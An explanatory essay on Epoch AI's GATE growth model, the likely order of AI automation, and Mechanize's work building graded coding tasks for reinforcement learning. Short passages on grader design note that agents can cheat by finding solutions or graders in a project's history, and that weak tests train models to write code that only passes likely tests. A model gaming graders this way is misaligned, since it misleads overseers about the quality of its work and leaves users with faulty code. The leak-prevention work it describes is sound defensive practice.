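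These rates are compatible with the ceiling only because automation keeps advancing. When 30 percent of tasks are automated, AI can multiply effective labor by at most 2.5, and growth of 20 percent a year would use up that gain in five years. To keep growing, the economy must automate more tasks, which takes far more compute. The default path therefore includes AI investment of about 25 trillion dollars in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn around 50 trillion dollars a year, so a planner who is certain of full automation will pay a great deal to reach it sooner.

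Three optional add-ons make the model's predictions more conservative. One reduces the effect of research spending, to reflect that companies capture only part of the benefit. Another makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three, dividing research spending by ten and having investors assume a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The first two add-ons together lowered initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output. The research add-on alone barely changed initial investment, perhaps because the planner can still spend freely on chips.

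Potlogea and Ho conclude that unautomated tasks hold back growth less than they had expected. But none of the add-ons accounts for the time it takes to build robots, change regulations or reorganize companies. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got growth of 10 percent in 2030. Users can't learn much about whether a takeoff will happen from a model that produces one at every setting.

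Actual investment has been far smaller. Epoch AI put spending by major AI firms in 2024 at roughly 200 billion dollars. Companies spent hundreds of billions on AI chips and data centers in 2025 and more in 2026, but even a trillion would be 4 percent of the model's figure. World output grew by about 3 percent in 2025, close to its recent average, and growth did not jump in 2026. Growth in 2027 would have to be more than seven times as high to match the model's default path.

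Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasons that even if AI could do all remote work tomorrow, which he takes to be about a quarter of all work, employers would have to automate nearly all of it within two years to produce such growth. Erdil also expected a much slower acceleration. He discussed his expectations with Barnett in Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, and the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth above 5 percent as 2055–2060.

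Epoch AI does not offer GATE's results as forecasts, and it explains in the documentation that the planner's early investment can differ widely from actual investment. This is a fair defense, but it also removes the basis for the growth figure, which depends on investment that nobody made. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also list other explanations, such as expected regulation, uncertainty about the cost of robots and mistakes in the model, and admit that they cannot identify the main one. The planner's certainty that AI will do every task seems a likely cause, since uncertainty about this alone cuts the recommended investment by several trillion dollars.

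The planner differs from real investors in other ways. Fradkin thinks companies underinvest because others share the benefits, while Benzell expects rival laboratories to waste compute by training similar models. Benzell adds that full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. A year earlier, he had advised Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate.

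### How GATE treats research

GATE includes research on chips and algorithms. For software, the equation is:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I_S^{\,\lambda}$$

This equation has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's equation for software efficiency $S$, but with spending $I_S$ in place of researchers and computing power. The left side here is a growth rate, so improvements get harder to find whenever $\phi$ is positive. Chip research follows the same equation with its own parameters. In both cases, progress also slows as the technology approaches a maximum, which for software is 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

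In these equations, AI speeds up research only by raising output, which pays for a larger research budget, and not by doing research itself. This effect is weak, because at the default $\lambda$ of 0.14 a tenfold budget makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues started from an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers, based on the chess program Stockfish, and reduced it to 0.14 partly because extra spending drives up prices. That reduction makes less sense for AI researchers, since a company can run more copies without bidding up salaries. At 0.4, a tenfold budget would make progress 2.5 times as fast.

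Users can raise $\lambda$, but GATE still cannot produce a software-only singularity of the usual kind. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent.

Greenblatt, who also reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought this side of the model was its main failing. He praised its account of how AI revenue pays for chip factories. But he thought its "fatal assumptions" amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people, which might speed up research or find quicker ways to make chips. GATE also sets aside no compute for research experiments, but Greenblatt believed AI companies used more compute for research than for training or for useful work. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much slower than his own median expectation.

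GATE holds total factor productivity $A$ constant, so in the model AI never discovers a drug, a material or a better way to run a factory. Ordinary work produces nearly all the gains from AI because the equations include no gains from research outside AI. GATE therefore assumes the 2025 essay's claim and cannot be used to test it.

Erdil and colleagues write that they left out the effect of research because it would lead to hyperbolic growth under many parameter values, which their method could not easily handle. In hyperbolic growth, output heads for infinity within a finite time. They had not found the effect to be small, and they acknowledge that omitting it may make their growth estimates too low. If anything, this suggests that research could matter a great deal once AI did it alongside ordinary work.

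Even within GATE, broad automation depends on AI research. By default, full automation takes a training run of about $10^{34}$ effective operations, after allowing for the 300-fold gain from extra computing time. At the starting price of chips and with no better software, a year-long run of that size would need about 10 quadrillion dollars' worth of chips, roughly 90 times world output. Better chips and algorithms have to make up most of the shortfall. GATE does support a more modest claim, that AI could raise growth a great deal by doing ordinary work even if it never contributed to science outside computing. Many economists doubt that too, so the result has some value, but it leaves open which use of AI would add more.

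### Replies and limits

Potlogea and Ho respond to their critics partly by noting that the criticism comes from both sides. Skeptics want the model to include robots, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers want it to include faster software progress and growth in total factor productivity. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people who are nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen are probably overconfident. They may be right, but the mix of critics is weak evidence for this, because errors in opposite directions need not cancel out.

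Golub, the most favorable reviewer, recommended publication and expected the model's treatment of chips and software to become a benchmark for economists. Fradkin also saw the model as a useful bridge between economists and technologists because it makes both groups state their assumptions.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which launched the model, advises readers to use it for broad patterns, not precise numbers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the model as having over forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and add-ons that can make the calculation especially unstable.

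Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE's predictions are probably poor near full automation and afterwards. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people already do. Once AI can do them all, the model's planner stops training, whereas real companies might well continue in order to build AI for work that no person can do.

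## Which work is automated first, and why Mechanize began with software

GATE ranks tasks by how much computing power they need but does not match them to jobs, as Erdil and Barnett do in the Epoch AI essay. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can take over research completely, because researchers do many kinds of work besides thinking.

Their main example is the medical scientist. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for this job and scores each by importance. Erdil and Barnett guessed that six of them, such as writing journal articles and grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. They count coding and writing reports as abstract reasoning. Only one of the six, standardizing drug dosages and manufacturing methods, is among the five most important tasks. The other four tasks in the top five include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue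 samples.

Some of the labels are odd. Planning and directing studies is mostly thinking, but Erdil and Barnett leave it out of the pure reasoning tasks. They include conferring with health departments, even though they list coordination with other people among the things research requires beyond reasoning. But changing a few labels would not affect the result much. If all 14 tasks took equal time and AI did the six pure reasoning tasks instantly, the same scientists could do 1.75 times as much work, because they would still have to do the other eight.

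Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use and those that need someone to be physically present. They conclude that much of research involves physical work or managing a long project.

But they did not label any ordinary jobs for comparison. Shop assistants who stock shelves and estate agents who show houses also do work that reasoning alone cannot do. The exercise is good evidence that a reasoning model cannot replace medical scientists, but no evidence that they are harder to replace than shop assistants.

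### Why AI research might come early

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so the argument from laboratory work hardly applies to them. The occupational survey's tasks are too broad to help much. The first one listed for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no help. The ratings are subjective, and future AI systems might do research in ways that no list of human tasks describes.

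Other features of AI research favor early automation. Few rules require a person to do it. AI companies know the work well and have years of records of it, including every change to their own code. Fairly little is lost when an attempt fails, and one excellent idea can make up for many useless ones, whereas a surgeon's successes do not make up for mistakes in the same way. An unreliable AI can therefore still be valuable in research.

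Hourly pay matters too, especially while AI workers are scarce. If running one costs 50 dollars an hour, an employer would lose money by replacing a clerk who earns 30 dollars an hour but save 250 dollars an hour by replacing a researcher who earns 300. Erdil and Barnett's advice to automate whatever the economy pays most for in total makes sense once AI labor is cheap and plentiful, but the first AI workers should go where an hour of work is worth most.

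Erdil and Barnett could reply that an AI able to do all of an AI researcher's job could also do most other office jobs. That may be true, but the order in which jobs are automated also depends on who adopts the technology first. An AI company can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it, while a bank has to buy the model, check it and reorganize its work around it.

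### Writing code and replacing engineers

Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, made a similar argument about software in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025). They observed that AI models already outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to keep coding agents on "a very short leash". The agents were unreliable, handled long contexts poorly, and could act on their own only in narrow ways.

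The founders blamed a shortage of suitable training data. They wrote that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power, and that the data available in 2025 for training AI software engineers was just as inadequate. They expected companies to train models on records of professionals at work and then use reinforcement learning in realistic simulations. The records come first because a model that always fails gets no rewards to learn from.

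They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but did not expect most engineers to lose their jobs immediately. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write nearly all machine code. Web developers had to write an endlessly scrolling page by hand in 2000 but could import it with a line or two by 2025, and employment in software grew over that period. Engineers whose tools write the code can spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating teams.

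To replace engineers completely, AI would have to do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Erdil and colleagues therefore thought that AI might start on software engineering earlier than on most other office work, yet be among the slowest to take it over completely. They gave no date, but Erdil had told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that he expected AI to be able, around 2045, to do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

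Others expect the change much sooner. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, thought the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of 2026. At about the same time, a METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

Mechanize's own staff are an example of what the founders predicted. In its guide for job applicants, Mechanize says its engineers write little code because "humans writing code is too slow". They spend most of their time directing coding agents and judging the results. The company was still hiring engineers, so automating the coding had changed their work without removing the need for them. However, this does little to support a date as late as 2045.

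### Why the company started with software

Software was a practical place to start because much of it can run in a simulation, and automatic tests can often check the results. Barnett also defends the choice by noting that software engineering accounts for a large and growing share of white-collar wages. He thinks a software-only singularity is unlikely, so he doesn't expect automating this work to bring an extraordinary gain beyond those wages. He adds that even if he were wrong, faster AI progress would be good because people alive today would get medical and economic benefits sooner.

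Selling coding environments to AI companies is consistent with expecting most value to come from ordinary work, since those companies sell coding agents to ordinary businesses. 智东西 reported in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an article on Google's talks with Mechanize, that Google wanted to improve its models' coding when OpenAI and Anthropic had attracted many developers with their own agents.

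Mechanize's customers also do AI research, and they can use a better coding agent for it as soon as the agent is trained. Mechanize therefore speeds up AI research, regardless of how valuable its founders think that research is. The effect is modest if the founders are right about bottlenecks. Otherwise, Mechanize has helped start the feedback loop they consider unlikely, and much more depends on whether Barnett is right that faster progress is good.

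### From an idea to a reward

Mechanize sells training environments to AI companies and does not train models itself. One engineer usually takes a task from idea to delivery in about a week. For example, the engineer might notice that coding agents ignore a project's conventions, such as by writing English words directly into the page when the app keeps all its text in translation files.

The engineer chooses a codebase where this matters, installs it with the necessary tools in an isolated container, and writes a prompt for a substantial new feature. New employees tend to underestimate current agents, so Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

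The grader usually has two parts. Automatic tests run the new feature and check what it does. They are reliable, but the prompt has to specify every detail they depend on, so it doesn't read like a normal request from a colleague. A language model follows written instructions to check the rest, such as whether the new text went into the translation files. It can judge work that no simple test covers, but it might score the same work differently a second time.

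Most of the effort goes into finding out why agents fail. A low score is fair if the agent ignored the project's conventions, but the task is faulty if a test expected a parameter name the agent couldn't have known. In one of Mechanize's examples, the prompt told an agent to push its work to the main branch. The agent made its own copy of the repository, pushed to the main branch there, and scored zero because the grader checked only the original.

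Finally, the AI company runs its model on the task many times. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the average of its group. In its simplest form, attempt $i$ out of $n$ gets the signal

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its score. If 8 of 32 attempts pass and a pass scores 1, each pass gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training reinforces attempts with a positive signal and discourages those with a negative one. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the signals are zero and the company has spent its computing power for nothing. A useful task is therefore one that the model can do only some of the time.

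The grader also has to be hard to cheat. In some tasks built from public code, an agent can find the solution, or even the grader, in the project's saved history. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the tests out of the agent's container until the agent has finished, and delete compiled files and caches that might reveal the answer. Another agent then searches for remaining leaks, and they discard the task if a review confirms that a leak would let an agent skip the work.

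Weak tests can do damage even when no agent tries to cheat. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Erdil describes a pop-up window that closes and loses the user's text if they select text inside it and release the mouse outside. Ordinary tests open the window, enter some text and save it, so they miss the fault. He thinks training on many such tests teaches models to write code that passes likely tests, even if it works less well for users.

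### What a task is worth

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task that takes an engineer a week. They based this on the cost of the computing power. An attempt at a difficult task already produced about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and they expected 500,000 within a year. At 15 dollars per million tokens, 64 attempts of that length would cost 480 dollars, and a company that used the task five times would spend 2,400 dollars. They argued that saving money on the task itself would waste that computing power, like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari.

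The comparison explains why spending on tasks should rise with spending on computing power, but not why the two amounts should be similar, since tires cost far less than the car. Also, 15 dollars is the price customers pay, and a company's own costs may be only a third of that. If so, and if companies spend a tenth as much on tasks as on the computing power to run them, the same calculation gives a price of 80 dollars.

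Mechanize has a stake in which work is automated first. An engineer paid $200,000 a year costs almost $4,000 a week, so the company must charge about that much for a week's work unless it can sell the same task to several customers.

The prediction has turned out to be at best half right. In the 2026 discussion where Erdil described the pop-up, his colleague Stephen Yang said that AI companies still want large numbers of cheaper tasks for training, but pay more per task for evaluations, the tests researchers use to compare versions of a model. Erdil added that companies run each evaluation task very often, which makes its quality worth more. Neither gave prices.

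### The Game Boy test

In May 2026 Mechanize released an example of what it considers a high-quality task. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes the task, in which a coding agent has 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld Nintendo console. The agent writes the emulator, a program that lets other computers run the console's games, from scratch in the programming language Rust.

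The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses in the same game should always produce the same pictures. The grader can therefore replay recorded button presses on both the agent's emulator and Mesen2, a very accurate existing emulator, and compare every frame. Other tests check sound and hardware behavior, but Epoch AI notes that the replays count most towards the score.

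The models of spring 2026 generally produced emulators that started games well but then ran them badly. According to Yang, most models tested their emulators by letting a game start and pressing nothing. More sophisticated models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes pressed buttons to get past the start menu. None played the games, although they could have compared their emulator with the accurate one for any sequence of button presses.

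This is useful evidence about what separates coding from engineering. The task was precise and the right answer was available, but the models did not look for the faults that a player would soon find. However, it is one task, and Yang and colleagues warn that the rankings may not reflect general software engineering ability. Human developers also improve emulators over years with bug reports from users, which no agent can collect in a day.

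### Environments that AI builds

Mechanize's founders expected AI companies to rely more on full-time experts and less on automatically generated tasks. *CodeMidas*, a project by Xiaomi and several universities, is evidence against the prediction about generated tasks. An AI agent takes a working program, removes one of its functions and writes a description of what is missing. It then runs the original program to get the correct results and builds tests from them. Before the task is used, the tests must fail twice on the incomplete program and pass four times on the original.

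Ye and colleagues made 5,545 tasks in this way and used them to train Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5. They also trained it on smaller sets and on about 8,000 tasks they had not cleaned or filtered. The table shows how often the model then succeeded on DeepSWE, an outside benchmark of software repairs, and on 200 *CodeMidas* tasks held out of training.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
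| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

A thousand good tasks produced slightly better results than eight thousand unfiltered ones on both tests. That supports Mechanize's emphasis on quality, but here AI agents did the checking that Mechanize pays engineers to do. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set produced a score only 0.6 points higher than the unfiltered one.

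The method has limits. It needs a working program to copy, and half of the missing pieces were no longer than about 142 lines of code. It cannot easily produce tasks in which a customer has only a vague idea of what to build, the kind of work Mechanize's founders consider hardest to grade. MiMo-V2.5 also started with a low score on DeepSWE, so a stronger model might gain less from the same tasks.

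The gains in *CodeMidas* are large, but they grew gradually as the researchers added tasks, without the sudden jump in ability that some people hope better environments will bring. A skeptical 2025 post mocks that hope in its title, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. Still, making training tasks is part of AI research, and agents now do much of it. Mechanize also uses AI to create some of its tasks and expects to automate more of this work. This is a small-scale case of AI helping to improve AI, a feedback loop that Mechanize's founders doubt can run away.

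### The order so far

Erdil and Barnett predicted which work AI would take over *completely* first, and AI has not yet taken over either research or a large share of ordinary jobs. Partial automation gives some evidence against their prediction, because progress at Anthropic had sped up markedly by October 2026, partly because of AI, while the world economy was growing at about its usual pace.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a single company full of AI experts will change sooner than the world economy. A fairer one would set Anthropic's researchers against accountants or lawyers whose employers had adopted AI just as eagerly. But AI companies' head start is one reason to expect AI research to be automated early, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as a distortion.

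The record in software suggests that the order of automation depends less on whether work is research than on how easily someone can check it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the point in its title. Both research and ordinary jobs include easily checked work. An AI researcher can measure whether a change makes a training program faster, and a bookkeeper can see whether two accounts agree. It is much harder to tell at the time whether an experiment was worth running or a client got good advice. If ease of checking matters most, AI will take over parts of both kinds of job at the same time, and people will keep the parts that are hardest to check.
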